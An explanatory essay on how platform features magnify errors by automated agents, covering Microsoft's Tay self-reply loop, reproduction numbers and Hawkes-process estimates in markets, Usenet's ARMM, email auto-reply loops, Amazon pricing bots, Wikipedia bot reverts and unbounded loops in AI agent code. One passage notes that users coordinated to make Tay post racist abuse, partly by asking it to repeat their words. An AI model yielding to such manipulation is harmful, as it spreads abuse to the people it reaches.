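# How platform features turn small errors by automated agents into large incidents

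## What does it mean for a platform to amplify an agent's error?

An automated agent is a program that acts on a platform without a person approving each action. Examples include social media bots, trading algorithms and AI agents, in which a language model chooses the next action and calls software tools to carry it out. The platform is the shared system the agent acts through, such as a social network, stock exchange, email service or cloud host. Automated agents make mistakes all the time, most of them too small for anyone to notice. A platform amplifies a mistake when its ordinary features, working as designed, make the consequences much larger than they would have been on one isolated computer.

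Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a small, clear case. The company launched it on Twitter (now X) on 23 March 2016, under the handle @TayandYou, to imitate the speech of a young American woman and learn from the people who wrote to it. Within 16 hours users had taught it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Shortly after midnight Pacific time on 30 March, the account started posting again. It made a few stray remarks, including one about smoking cannabis in front of the police, but otherwise repeated the sentence "You are too fast, please take a rest".

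When Microsoft's Tay chatbot came back online, it posted several times per second to more than 200,000 followers, according to Meyer's *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (2016). Russell Thomas, a security data scientist quoted in The Loop's *Microsoft's troubled AI chatbot briefly hacked this morning, then shut down* (2016), counted over 4,200 posts in 15 minutes, or about 4.7 a second. This is one person's count, but it fits the difference between two other figures. Wikipedia's *Tay (bot)* (2020) gives more than 96,000 posts for the first run, and ZDNet's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy* gives a total of about 100,000 after the second, before deletions reduced it. Microsoft ended the episode by making the account private, according to The Guardian's *Microsoft's racist chatbot returns with drug-smoking Twitter meltdown* (2016).

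The sentence was harmless. In a private chat window, one person would have read it once and thought little of it. On Twitter, the account posted it to 214,000 followers, according to International Business Times. If each of the 4,200 posts went to every follower, that made nearly 900 million deliveries. Most of those followers were surely not reading Twitter at the time, and nobody knows how many posts they read, but the posts caused no more than irritation.

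### How one reply set off the next

Programs use a platform through its API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program can send to another. According to Twitter's *Frequently Asked Questions* for developers, nearly every feature of the website had an API command. To post from an account, a program also needs an access token, a credential that lets it act on that account with certain permissions. On Twitter, posting required a read-write token rather than a read-only one. Tokens had no expiry date and worked until someone revoked them, even if the account holder changed the password. A bot with a read-write token could therefore post again without anyone's approval.

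A reply bot also needs a trigger, the event that makes it act. On Twitter the natural trigger was a mention, which Twitter defined in *What are @replies and mentions?* as any post with an account's handle anywhere in the text. Twitter notified the person mentioned. A program could also detect the mention through a live stream that Twitter offered to developers, and act on it at once.

Tay's loop, as reporters reconstructed it, went like this:

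1. A user wrote a post containing @TayandYou.
2. Twitter passed the post to Tay's program as a mention.
3. The program replied "You are too fast, please take a rest", with @TayandYou at the front of the reply.
4. Twitter registered the reply as a new mention of @TayandYou and passed it to Tay's program, which went back to step 3. From here on the loop needed no user.

Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know how Tay's own handle got into its replies, but an ordinary programming mistake would be enough to cause it. When a person replied to a post in 2016, Twitter's apps filled in the handles of the author and anyone else the post mentioned. Because the apps did this instead of Twitter's servers, each developer had to get it right, and some didn't. fuzzy notepad's *Twitter's missing manual* (2016), a guide to the site's less obvious rules published less than six weeks before the Tay loop, describes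 people whose apps put their own handle at the start of a reply. A program that copies every handle from the post it is answering, without removing its own, will address the reply to itself.

### Why every follower saw the posts

W3C's *Socialwg/Social API/Twitter API* records that Twitter delivered an ordinary post to the home timelines of all the sender's followers. A reply that began with someone's handle appeared only in the timelines of people who followed both the sender and that person. This spared followers half of a conversation with a stranger and made busy reply bots bearable. Tay posted about 1.7 times a second for 16 hours in its first run, and the rule presumably kept most of those posts out of its followers' home timelines.

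The rule doesn't limit who sees a post that begins with the sender's own handle, because the sender and the recipient are the same account and everyone who follows one follows the other. fuzzy notepad had pointed this out about people who reply to themselves. Tay's posting rate on 30 March was less than three times its earlier average, but its posts had gone from reaching almost none of its followers to reaching all of them.

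The rule was certainly in force at the time. Twitter's *Coming soon* (2016), published on 24 May, announced a plan to let new posts that begin with a username reach all followers, a change the company later decided not to prioritise. A US government guide, *Twitter's evolution and what it means for your government account* (2016), still described the old rule for replies at the end of June. Wikipedia attributes the flood to the posts' mention of Tay's username, but if another user's handle had come first, only people who followed both Tay and that user would have seen them.

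Thomas noticed that the posts also carried other people's handles, so those people would have received notifications whether or not they followed Tay. That may explain why, according to ZDNet, people who unfollowed the account kept receiving its posts, and some said the posts stopped only when they blocked it.

### What Microsoft explained, and what reporters guessed

In a statement printed in *TayTweets* (Bolton, 2016), Microsoft said that Tay was "inadvertently activated on Twitter for a brief period of time" during testing. This explains why the bot was running but not why it repeated itself, which Microsoft does not appear to have explained since.

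The self-reply mechanism is therefore the reporters' inference, and their confidence in it varied. International Business Times stated it as fact without giving a source. Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* prefaced its version with "At a guess". The Register's *Microsoft's bigoted teen bot flirts with illegali-Tay in brief comeback* quoted a user's remark that the bot had got into an infinite loop by tweeting itself, but also supposed that users were bombarding it with messages. Hill, in *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return*, wrote that Tay retweeted itself, which would mean it was passing existing posts on to its followers, whereas the other reports describe new posts.

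The speed of the burst doesn't show whether Tay was caught in a loop or answering a crowd of users, because it had already kept up more than a post a second for most of a day by answering people. Who saw the posts is better evidence. Replies to a crowd would normally have begun with the users' handles, and Tay's followers would have seen very few of them. The sentence filled their timelines, so Tay's own handle very probably came first. It is less certain that Tay was answering its own posts, because a bot could address every reply to itself by mistake and still ignore those replies. But the text of the reply suggests that Tay was answering an account that wrote very fast, and no account was writing to @TayandYou faster than Tay.

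The message's wording suggests that it was, as Business Insider guessed, an automatic response to users who wrote to Tay too often, meant to protect the bot from spam. If so, a safeguard kept the loop going. The program may have counted recent messages from each sender and, above some threshold, sent the warning instead of a normal reply. When Tay replied to itself, each warning would have counted as another message from an over-active user, so the count would never have fallen and the warnings would never have stopped. If the program had ignored excess messages instead, the loop would have ended the first time the limit took effect. This explanation depends on how one sentence is read, though it's hard to think of a more natural reading.

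Whatever limits Twitter set in 2016 did not stop Tay. By January 2021 Twitter capped accounts at 2,400 posts a day, which Tay would have passed in under nine minutes at its 30 March rate. Tay's 96,000 posts in 16 hours suggest that it had an exemption or that the cap was much looser in 2016. Twitter's *Automation rules and best practices* (2016), in a version dated eight days after the loop, treated automated replies to many users as abuse unless the recipients had in some way asked for them. A bot that answers only the accounts that write to it passes that test, and so, arguably, does a bot that answers itself. The platform, now called X, is stricter. It allows unverified accounts 200 replies a day, which Tay would have used up in about 43 seconds. Roboin's *X tests new reply control option targeting followers of followed accounts* (2026) reports that X is also restricting replies made through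 the API to reduce low-quality engagement farming.

### Four ways to enlarge an error, and the effect of speed

Tay's error grew because each post reached a large audience and because each post led to another. Those are two of the four ways in which a platform can enlarge a mistake:

- One action reaches many people or systems at once, and the number it reaches is its fan-out.
- The agent's output comes back to it as input, directly or through other agents, in a feedback loop that grows or dies out according to its reproduction number, the average number of further automated actions that one action sets off.
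- A single fault repeats across many requests or many copies of a program, as it did in 2012 when one outdated server cost the trading firm Knight Capital $460 million.
- One command does wide or irreversible damage, usually because the access token behind it covers far more than the task requires.

Speed affects all four, because it determines how much happens before a person can act. Tay's loop posted 4.7 times a second, so even if an engineer had noticed it immediately and taken one minute to shut it down, about 280 posts would have gone out. The same bug in a bot that posted once an hour would have produced one or two odd messages, and somebody would probably have fixed it the same morning. Stock exchanges therefore use circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically halt activity when a measured quantity passes a threshold, rather than relying on people to react in time.

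How much harm a delay does also depends on whether anyone can undo the result. Tay's posts were easy to delete, and the account's total had already dropped from 100,000 to 98,900 when ZDNet reported on the deletions, but deleting a post does nothing for a person who has already read it. A sent email, a completed trade or the deletion of a database without a backup is harder to undo.

### Accidents and attacks

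Tay failed twice in eight days, in different ways. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, blamed the first failure on "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". Users set out to make the bot post abuse, and some succeeded just by asking it to repeat their words. Microsoft said an employee switched the bot on by mistake on 30 March. If that is right, nobody intended the second failure, which resulted from how the bot and Twitter worked.

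An incident is an attack if somebody seeks the harmful outcome, and an accident otherwise. The same mechanism can produce both. In both weeks, mentions triggered Tay's replies, and the same access to the account published them. The distinction matters most for remedies, because attackers can adapt. Making a bot ignore its own posts permanently stops it from replying to itself by accident, but an attacker who runs into the same check can open a second account and have the two accounts reply to each other.

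It can be hard to tell whether an incident was an accident or an attack. Thomas believed that someone had hacked Tay's account on 30 March. The posts differed in style and structure from the bot's earlier ones, and the last was an image of binary code that spelled out "u suck". Hill found this evidence compelling. ZDNet concluded from Microsoft's statement that there had been no hack, although the statement did not mention hacking. An accident still seems the likelier explanation. A company whose account had been hijacked a week after a public humiliation would have had good reason to say so, but Microsoft instead admitted to its own mistake. The repeated sentence also reads like a stock reply from a chatbot's code, and an intruder would have had little reason to send that to 200,000 people. But if Thomas was right, Twitter's rule about handles would still have delivered the intruder's posts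 to the same followers.

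## How does one faulty action become thousands?

The growth of a chain of automated actions depends mainly on its reproduction number, R. In epidemiology, where the term comes from, R is the average number of people one infected person infects.

Suppose ten bots read every post on a network, and each has a 9% chance of answering any post it reads. A faulty post then gets 0.9 answers on average, and this average is R. Those answers lead to 0.81 more, the next round adds 0.729, and so on. Counting the first post, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1, or 10 posts in this example.

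Adding an eleventh bot raises R to 0.99 and the expected total to 100 posts. With a twelfth, R is 1.08 and the expected total has no limit. A looser trigger rule can have the same effect, since R reaches 1 if the original ten bots answer 10% of posts instead of 9%. When R is far below 1, changes of this size make little difference, and going from five bots to six raises the expected total only from 1.8 posts to 2.2. An operator can therefore loosen a rule several times without noticing any effect, then get a runaway cascade from the next small change.

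Even when R is above 1, a fault can die out by chance. If each of the ten bots had a 12% chance of answering, R would be 1.2, but about two-thirds of faulty posts would still die out within a few rounds. A developer who triggered the fault three times would have more than a one-in-four chance of seeing it die out every time.

When a bot always answers itself, as Tay probably did, each reply triggers exactly one more. R is 1 with no random variation, so the posts pile up at a steady rate until somebody intervenes. One line of code that makes the bot ignore its own posts reduces R to 0.

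### From posts to exposures

The number of posts is only part of the damage. A rough measure of the whole is:

exposures = posts per second × seconds until stopped × audience per post

An exposure is one delivery to one recipient, so a person who receives the same message 50 times counts 50 times.

In a hypothetical case, a faulty sensor sends six false flood warnings a minute to a network of bots, which post the warnings and react to each other's posts. Each post triggers 0.9 more on average (R = 0.9), so each warning leads to an average of ten posts, and the network produces 60 posts a minute. Each post goes to 1,000 followers, and the operator needs half an hour to shut the network down. The table shows the effect of changing one of these values at a time.

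| Case | Posts per second | Seconds until stopped | Audience per post | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (R = 0.9) | 1 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 1,800,000 |
| R rises to 0.99 | 10 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 18,000,000 |
| R falls to 0.8 | 0.5 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 900,000 |
| R falls to 0 | 0.1 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 180,000 |
| Smaller audience | 1 | 1,800 | 100 | 180,000 |
| Stopped in 3 minutes | 1 | 180 | 1,000 | 180,000 |
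| Stopped in 10 seconds | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

(The figures ignore the time that reactions take to build up, so the last one is somewhat too high.)

Cutting any factor tenfold removes nine-tenths of the exposures, but some factors can be cut further than others. Even if the bots stop reacting to each other altogether, the sensor's own six warnings a minute still go out. A smaller audience also makes the bots less useful when they are right. Stopping time can fall from half an hour to a few seconds if a program does the stopping instead of a person, which prevents more exposures than any other change in this example.

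When R is above 1, R and the stopping time matter far more than the size of the audience, because the posts multiply. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) gives the growth rate as R − 1 divided by the average delay between an action and the actions it triggers, assuming that long delays are exponentially rarer than short ones. With an R of 1.2 and an average delay of ten seconds, one faulty post leads to about 15 posts after one minute, 2,400 after five minutes and 977,000 after ten. Stopping the cascade at five minutes instead of ten therefore cuts the total about 400-fold. Lowering R to 1.1 leaves about 4,400 posts after ten minutes, and lowering it to 0.9 leaves at most ten on average, however long the operator takes to stop the cascade. Cutting the audience tenfold only cuts exposures tenfold, unless some recipients are bots that react to what they receive,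 in which case a smaller audience also lowers R.

### Events that raise the rate of later events

To estimate R from real data, researchers need a model of when events happen as well as how many there are. The usual choice is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971 and which seismologists use for aftershocks. Each event temporarily raises the rate at which further events occur:

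rate at time t = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate of events from outside, the tᵢ are the times of past events, and the kernel φ describes how much an event raises the rate and how quickly the effect fades. The area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of events that one event triggers directly. This ratio is the same quantity as R, except that the events need not be automated actions.

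The flood warnings fit this form. The background rate μ is 0.1 posts a second. If each post raises the rate by 0.09 posts a second and the effect fades over about ten seconds, n is 0.09 × 10 = 0.9. In a steady state, the mean rate must equal the background rate plus n times itself, so it is μ/(1 − n), or one post a second, as before. Earlier events therefore trigger a fraction n of all events, here 90%.

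### How much of a market's activity is feedback?

Financial markets have the best data for this kind of estimate. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) studied 24.3 million changes in the mid-price of the E-mini, a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of US shares, between January 1998 and August 2010. The mid-price is the average of the highest bid and the lowest offer. They treated each change as an event and fitted a Hawkes process to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. They assumed a constant background rate within each window and an exponential kernel, meaning that an event's effect on later events fades at a single rate.

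Filimonov and Sornette estimated n, the average number of further price changes that each price change directly triggers. It was about 0.3 until mid-2000, 0.6 by late 2002 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. At 0.3, each price change with an outside cause leads to 1.4 changes in total, counting itself, and at 0.75 it leads to 4. When they kept the number of price changes in each day but scattered them at random, the estimates fell well below those from the real data, so the rise in n didn't simply reflect busier trading. They linked the rise to the spread of algorithmic trading.

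They also compared two bad days in 2010. On 27 April, prices fell after a rating agency downgraded Greek and Portuguese debt, and n stayed in its normal range. On 6 May, the day of the Flash Crash, prices and trading volume moved by similar amounts, but n rose from an average of 72% to a peak of 95%. By the geometric sum, one outside event would have led to 20 price changes at that peak, compared with fewer than 4 at the average. The estimate was already unusually high about 15 minutes before the peak, so they thought n could serve as a warning. Two days are weak evidence for that, and n doesn't always rise under stress. In short-term electricity trading, *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) found a ratio close to 1 in both calm and stressed periods, with a difference of only 0.0025.

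### The dispute over the market estimates

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, who worked at the investment firm Capital Fund Management, fitted a model to the same contract in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013). They found that n had stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011, a very different result. They used two-month periods and a power-law kernel, in which an event's influence fades so slowly that some of it lasts for days. In their view, automation had made reactions faster but not more numerous.

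To explain the earlier result, they generated artificial data in which n was always 1 and only the speed of the reactions increased over the years. They analysed these data with an exponential kernel and 30-minute windows. The estimates came out below 1 and rose steadily from 1998, much as in the 2012 paper, because slow reactions fell outside the window in the early years and more of them fell inside it as they sped up.

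Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, accepted that short windows lower the estimate but argued that the rival method raises it by more. They too used artificial data:

- With a true n of 0.7, a few abnormally long gaps between events (1% of all gaps) pushed the power-law estimate to about 0.98. The exponential kernel was hardly affected.
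- Fitting the wrong variety of power law added about 0.2.
- Events with no feedback at all, whose background rate merely shifted from time to time, could give an n of about 1.

The last result is the most damaging, because a two-month period of trading surely contains such shifts. Later work that allows the background rate to change has mostly supported values below 1. Wehrli and Sornette (2022) estimated in *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks* that feedback amplifies outside disturbances about fivefold in equity futures and twofold in exchange rates. However, the dispute is unresolved, and Sornette is a party to it.

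Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, calls the matter unsettled and identifies a new source of error. In the combined price feed for US stocks, one real price move often appears as two changes less than a millisecond apart, because updates from different exchanges arrive at slightly different times. The model treats the second change as a reaction to the first. For eight heavily traded stocks, the raw data implied about three times as much triggering within one second as the cleaned data. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so this error doesn't affect it, but the example shows how much estimates of triggering depend on what counts as an event.

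Sornette's 2026 paper suggests why estimates close to 1 are so common. He simulated a process whose n briefly jumped from 0.65 to 1.35. A model that assumed a constant n typically returned 0.96, although the true average over time was 0.79. A market that is usually stable and occasionally, briefly, unstable could therefore look as if it were always close to instability.

Hardiman and colleagues agreed with Filimonov and Sornette that triggering within about half an hour had increased as trading became automated. This increase may matter more for accidents than the disputed total, because reactions that once took hours now take seconds, leaving people much less time to intervene.

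### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The simple formulas assume that R stays constant, but in a large cascade it can't. The example with 977,000 posts in ten minutes would need enough bots to write them and an API that accepted them. Real cascades run out of agents or hit a rate limit, a cap on how many actions an account may take in a given time. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found in experiments that errors spread quickly through groups of highly connected AI agents and then levelled off. *A branching construction for nonlinear Hawkes processes* (2026) proves that forced pauses can also slow a cascade, turning exponential growth into linear growth even when each event would otherwise trigger one or more others, although with other settings the growth remains exponential.

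R can also change because the triggers respond to the event. On the day of the Flash Crash, one program aimed to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, so it sold faster as other traders became more active. Such a change may be hard to see from event counts alone. Sornette applied his method to the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea. Transmission in hospitals had collapsed by 28 May, but new cases kept rising for a while because people already infected had yet to fall ill. Similarly, if bots react slowly, a cascade could keep growing after the operator has fixed the fault.

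The geometric sum also starts from a single error, but a thousand copies of a program that share a bug can produce a thousand faulty actions at once, even with an R of 0. Automatic retries can multiply these further. Making the copies ignore each other would not prevent any of this. Such a burst looks much like feedback on a graph of activity, but the timing differs because triggered events follow earlier ones at characteristic delays. Sornette's method uses those delays, and it wrongly detected runaway feedback less than 1% of the time in simulations of surges caused entirely by outside events.

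People also share a malfunctioning bot's posts, mock them or write to the bot to see what happens, and some of their posts trigger more automated ones. An R that counts only the posts bots trigger directly in each other leaves out these links. How many people join in depends on how funny or alarming the error is, so it can't be predicted from the trigger rules alone.

### Ratios measured among AI agents

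The clearest measurements for AI agents come from Moltbook, a discussion site launched in January 2026 on which only AI agents are supposed to post. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, collected 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from its first three and a half days. A post received 7.70 direct replies on average, but a comment received only 0.07. The geometric sum gives 7.70/(1 − 0.07), or about 8.3 comments per post, which is what the site had. (The match is no test of the theory, since every comment must answer either a post or another comment.)

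Other samples also show that few comments drew replies. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found 0.153 replies per first-level comment in the site's first week and 0.008 per second-level comment. *Interaction Theater* (2026) found that 5% of 3.5 million comments collected over three weeks answered another comment, which implies an R of about 0.05. The agents were quick, with a median of 24 seconds before the first comment on a post in Holtz's data, but their conversations rarely went past the first level of comments. A mistaken post on Moltbook would have drawn several automated reactions and very few reactions to those.

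These figures don't show that AI agents are safe from cascades. Eziz warns that they are not direct estimates of a branching ratio, because the site's ranking of posts, its moderation or the agents' schedules could have kept replies low. An average over thousands of threads would also hide a few that grew very large. Reply counts also miss other ways agents pass things on, such as copying another agent's message into a new post. In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates.

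Other researchers track the errors instead of the messages. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines a reproduction number for false claims that language models make up and pass to each other. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses an amplification factor for factual errors along a chain of agents, where a value above 1 means the errors grow. An agent that answers every message but corrects the mistakes in it would have a high reproduction number for messages and a low one for errors.

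## Why do bots get stuck answering themselves or each other?

A bot gets stuck when one of its own messages, or a reply from another bot, happens to meet the condition that makes it act. Programmers usually write that condition with people's messages in mind.

### ARMM, 1993

In early 1993 users of Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion boards called newsgroups, were arguing about anonymous posts, many of which came through a server run by someone known as Julf. Richard Depew, a user in Ohio, wanted to keep these posts out of the science newsgroups, so he wrote a program called Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation, or ARMM. It was supposed to recognise posts from Julf's server and cancel them by sending control messages, which Usenet's computers treated as instructions to delete a post.

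Depew emailed a warning to the recent anonymous posters, and a copy survives in the Cypherpunks mailing list's *Re* (1993). He promised to run ARMM for less than 48 hours, over a weekend, if he ran it at all, and to switch it off if Julf agreed to a compromise. The notice limited how long the program would run but not how many messages it could send.

On the night of 30 March, ARMM's own control messages triggered its test for anonymous posts, according to the *ARMM* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang. Each message set off another, and over 200 of them landed in news.admin.policy, the newsgroup where people discussed how to run Usenet. They crashed at least one mail system and angered people who paid line charges to receive Usenet. Templeton's *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse* traces the first use of "spam" for a Usenet post to this flood. Depew soon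 apologised and used the word himself.

The messages also got longer. Each one copied the subject line, the ID and some other headers of the message before it and added more text, until the headers filled several screens. If the messages formed a single chain and each added the same amount, the 200th carried 200 additions, and all 200 messages together carried 20,100 (1 + 2 + … + 200), compared with 200 if nothing had been copied. Even a loop that repeats at a steady rate can therefore put a rapidly growing load on a platform, because the total amount of text grows with the square of the number of rounds.

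Templeton notes that people later brought newsgroup spam under control by applying the principles behind Depew's ARMM "with better software engineering skills".

### Email auto-replies

A bot that skips its own messages can still get stuck replying to another bot. Suppose two colleagues switch on out-of-office replies before going on holiday, and one then emails the other. The second colleague's program replies that she is away, and the first colleague's program replies to that reply. Each reply triggers one more, so the reproduction number, R, is 1, and unless something stops them the two programs carry on until somebody comes back.

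Mailing lists make this worse because they forward each message to every subscriber. In December 1995, a subscriber to a mailing list about web robots installed a vacation responder that began answering its own replies and clogged the list. If a list had three subscribers whose programs answered everything it sent them, one message would lead to 3 replies, then 9, then 27, and the tenth round alone would have 59,049. Programmers call this multiplication of replies "sorcerer's apprentice mode."

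Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, an internet standards document better known as RFC 3834, set out how to prevent both kinds of loop. The main rules are these:

- An automatic reply should carry a header field, "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied", which people don't normally see. Programs should not answer a message whose Auto-Submitted field has any value other than "no".
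- An out-of-office program should not send the same notice to the same sender more than once in several days. Moore recommends seven as the default.
- An automatic reply can leave its return address empty, and a program must not answer a message with an empty return address.
- An out-of-office program should answer only if its owner's address appears among the named recipients. This excludes most mail from lists.

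The rules overlap, which is useful because they depend on different people. Marking messages works only if one program adds the mark and the other looks for it, but the seven-day rule works even if only one program follows it. In the holiday example, the second colleague's program would send one notice, receive an automatic answer and stay silent, because it had already notified that sender.

Moore also recommends that replies contain little of the message they answer, to stop people from using responders to pass on spam or viruses. Following this rule would also have kept ARMM's headers from growing.

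RFC 3834 provides an official header for marking automatic mail, but not all such mail is marked. Martin, a developer who wrote a detector for automatic mail and ran it on about 100,000 messages, found that recognising it reliably is not always easy. The seven-day rule suits a program that has one thing to tell each sender, but a help-desk program has to answer every request, and so does an AI agent that handles its owner's correspondence. An AI agent may also word each reply differently, so a check for repeated text would not detect the loop. Moore wrote the rules for email only and did not consider their use on Usenet or in instant messaging, so developers on other platforms had to solve the problem again.

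### Two booksellers on Amazon

Bots can also form a loop without exchanging messages, if each reacts to something the other changes. In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook on developmental biology. Amazon had 15 used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones. The new copies were priced at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011).

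Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the cause by watching the page for over a week. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by the same number:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

After n rounds, a price is 1.2684ⁿ times its starting value, so $100 becomes about $23.4 million in 52 rounds.

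The published prices support Eisen's explanation. Starting from bordeebook's $2,198,177.95, ten rounds of the two fixed rules should give $23,698,697. The actual peak, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93. The $41 difference is about what one would expect from rounding the two factors, so the rules account for practically the whole rise.

Each rule was reasonable by itself. profnath wanted to price slightly below the competition. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath did. He also considered that some buyers might pay extra for a seller with better ratings. If profnath had faced a competitor who set prices by hand, it would have undercut that price slightly and stopped. The trouble came from the product of the two factors. Prices rise without limit when the product is above 1 and fall towards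 zero when it is below 1. Two sellers who each undercut the other by profnath's margin would halve their prices in about 204 rounds.

In this loop R was exactly 1, since each price change led to one more, and the two programs together made only about two changes a day. The size of the error grew, however, so a price ceiling would have caught the problem early, while an alarm based on the number of actions would not have gone off. Eisen remarks that neither program had a "built-in sanity check". If the sellers started near the prices they later returned to, they would have needed 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to reach the peak, and a limit of $1,000 would have stopped them in the ninth round.

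The price climb ended when a person intervened. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath noticed it. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97, again 1.2706 times as much. The sellers mainly harmed their own chances of a sale, since a buyer could still get a used copy for an ordinary price. The programs also changed prices only once a day. At one round a minute, the climb would have taken less than an hour.

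### Do Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia relies on bots for repetitive editing, and two bots with conflicting rules could in principle undo each other's work for ever. The best-known evidence that this happens is *Even good bots fight*, a 2017 paper by Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues. It examined reverts, which are edits that restore a page to an earlier version, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Over those ten years, a bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human editor reverted other humans 3 times. Bots also reverted each other back more often than people did, but more slowly, typically after about a month. The paper described these exchanges as "fights" that sometimes lasted for years.

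Later that year, Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker published a reanalysis that disputed the description. They repeated the count, but also read the summaries that bots attach to their edits, looked at individual cases in context, and sorted the reverts by what the bots were doing. They found that the great majority of the reverts were routine maintenance, much of it cooperative.

Routine maintenance of redirects can look like a fight between bots. Suppose article A has been renamed B, and visitors to A are redirected to B. Editors then rename B to C, so a bot changes the redirect at A to point to C. A year later, the editors restore the title B, and another bot points A back to B, which returns the page at A to its exact earlier text. A program that compares versions will record that the second bot reverted the first, although both bots correctly followed the editors' decisions. Links between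 language editions, which bots maintained on every article at the time, produced many similar cases.

Both teams counted real events, but Tsvetkova's measured how often one bot undid another's edit, while Geiger and Halfaker asked why. Only the second question is relevant to loops, because in a loop each action causes the next. The Guardian's coverage of the first paper described one of the fiercest battles, between Xqbot and Darknessbot, which clashed over 3,629 articles in 2009 and 2010. One bot made more than 2,000 reverts and the other more than 1,700. That is about one revert per article, whereas two bots in a loop would have returned to the same articles repeatedly. The typical delay of a month also suggests that bots were making routine passes over pages or responding to new changes by editors, more than reacting to each other.

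Geiger and Halfaker did find some genuine conflicts between bots, so the danger is real. But their reanalysis is the more convincing of the two papers, and the raw number of reverts is a very poor measure of how many bots are stuck.

### Loops inside an AI agent

The bots described so far have fixed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can work out whether they will loop. Whether an AI agent stops often depends on the output of a language model. The agent typically works in cycles. The program sends the model a task, and the model outputs a request for a tool, such as a web search. The program then runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. Repeating this cycle several times is normal, but a problem arises if only the model's output can end it.

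Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this an infinite agentic loop in *When Agents Do Not Stop*. They define it as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps "without an effective termination condition". The path can lie within one agent or run through several. "Infinite" here means that the code sets no firm limit, so a loop that fits the definition may still stop after two rounds every time it runs.

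Their main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project for building AI applications. One of its functions handles models from the company Moonshot, and works like this:

1. The program sends the conversation to the model.
2. The model's reply includes a label giving the reason it stopped writing. If the label is "tool_calls", the model wants to use a tool.
3. If the tool is a web search, the program adds the model's request and a tool message to the conversation.
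4. The program goes back to step 1 with the longer conversation, and leaves the loop only when the label changes.

There is no maximum number of searches and no time limit, so a model that keeps requesting searches will keep getting them. The code contains a "break" command, but it ends only a smaller loop inside step 3.

As with ARMM's headers, the total amount of text grows faster than the number of rounds. If a conversation starts at 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and grows by 500 each round, 100 calls to the model would send it about 2.6 million tokens, compared with 100,000 if the conversation stayed the same length.

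In other projects the loop came from code meant to repair mistakes. LiteRAG prompts a model for a plan and tries again if the answer is in the wrong format or fails a check. A virtual assistant published by the chipmaker NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by adding the line "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calling the model again. Neither limits the number of retries. Both work well when the fault is temporary, but if it persists, for example because the model can't handle the request, each failed retry triggers another. Retries of this kind made up 17 of the 68 failures that Hou and colleagues confirmed, slightly more than any other pattern. Another 14 were conversations among several agents with no limit on the number of turns.

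The popular toolkits for building agents all let developers limit how many steps an agent takes. LangChain can cap the number of iterations, and OpenAI's toolkit can cap the number of turns. Some developers leave the limit out or switch it off. Others put it in the wrong place. For example, an agent may be limited to ten turns per run, while a second program checks its work and runs it again whenever the result is poor. There is then no limit on the number of runs.

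### How common are these loops?

Hou and colleagues built a program called IAL-Scan to look for such code at scale. It reads an agent's source code without running it and maps which parts can lead to which others, including connections that exist only through a toolkit. It searches the map for cycles that call a model or tool, or that make the stored conversation grow, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

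They ran it on 6,549 GitHub projects and found 340 candidates in 264 of them. A language model reduced these to 74, and two of the researchers checked each one by hand. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, so 91.9% of the 74 alerts were correct. The six false alarms were real cycles, but each had a limit that the program failed to recognise.

It is tempting to divide 47 by 6,549 and conclude that about 0.7% of AI agents get stuck. The study doesn't support this, for several reasons:

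- The researchers read code and did not watch agents at work. A confirmed failure is a loop that could run without limit, and there is no record of how often any of the 68 did. An agent whose model nearly always stops by itself counts the same as one that gets stuck every day.
- The 91.9% is the share of alerts that were right. It gives no indication of how many loops the program missed. Hou and colleagues found seven missed cases by checking the alerts of two other methods, but they ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found candidates. Nobody made the same check on the other 6,285.
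- The language model used as a filter was inconsistent. Two repeat runs on the same candidates kept 64 and 60 of the 68 real failures.
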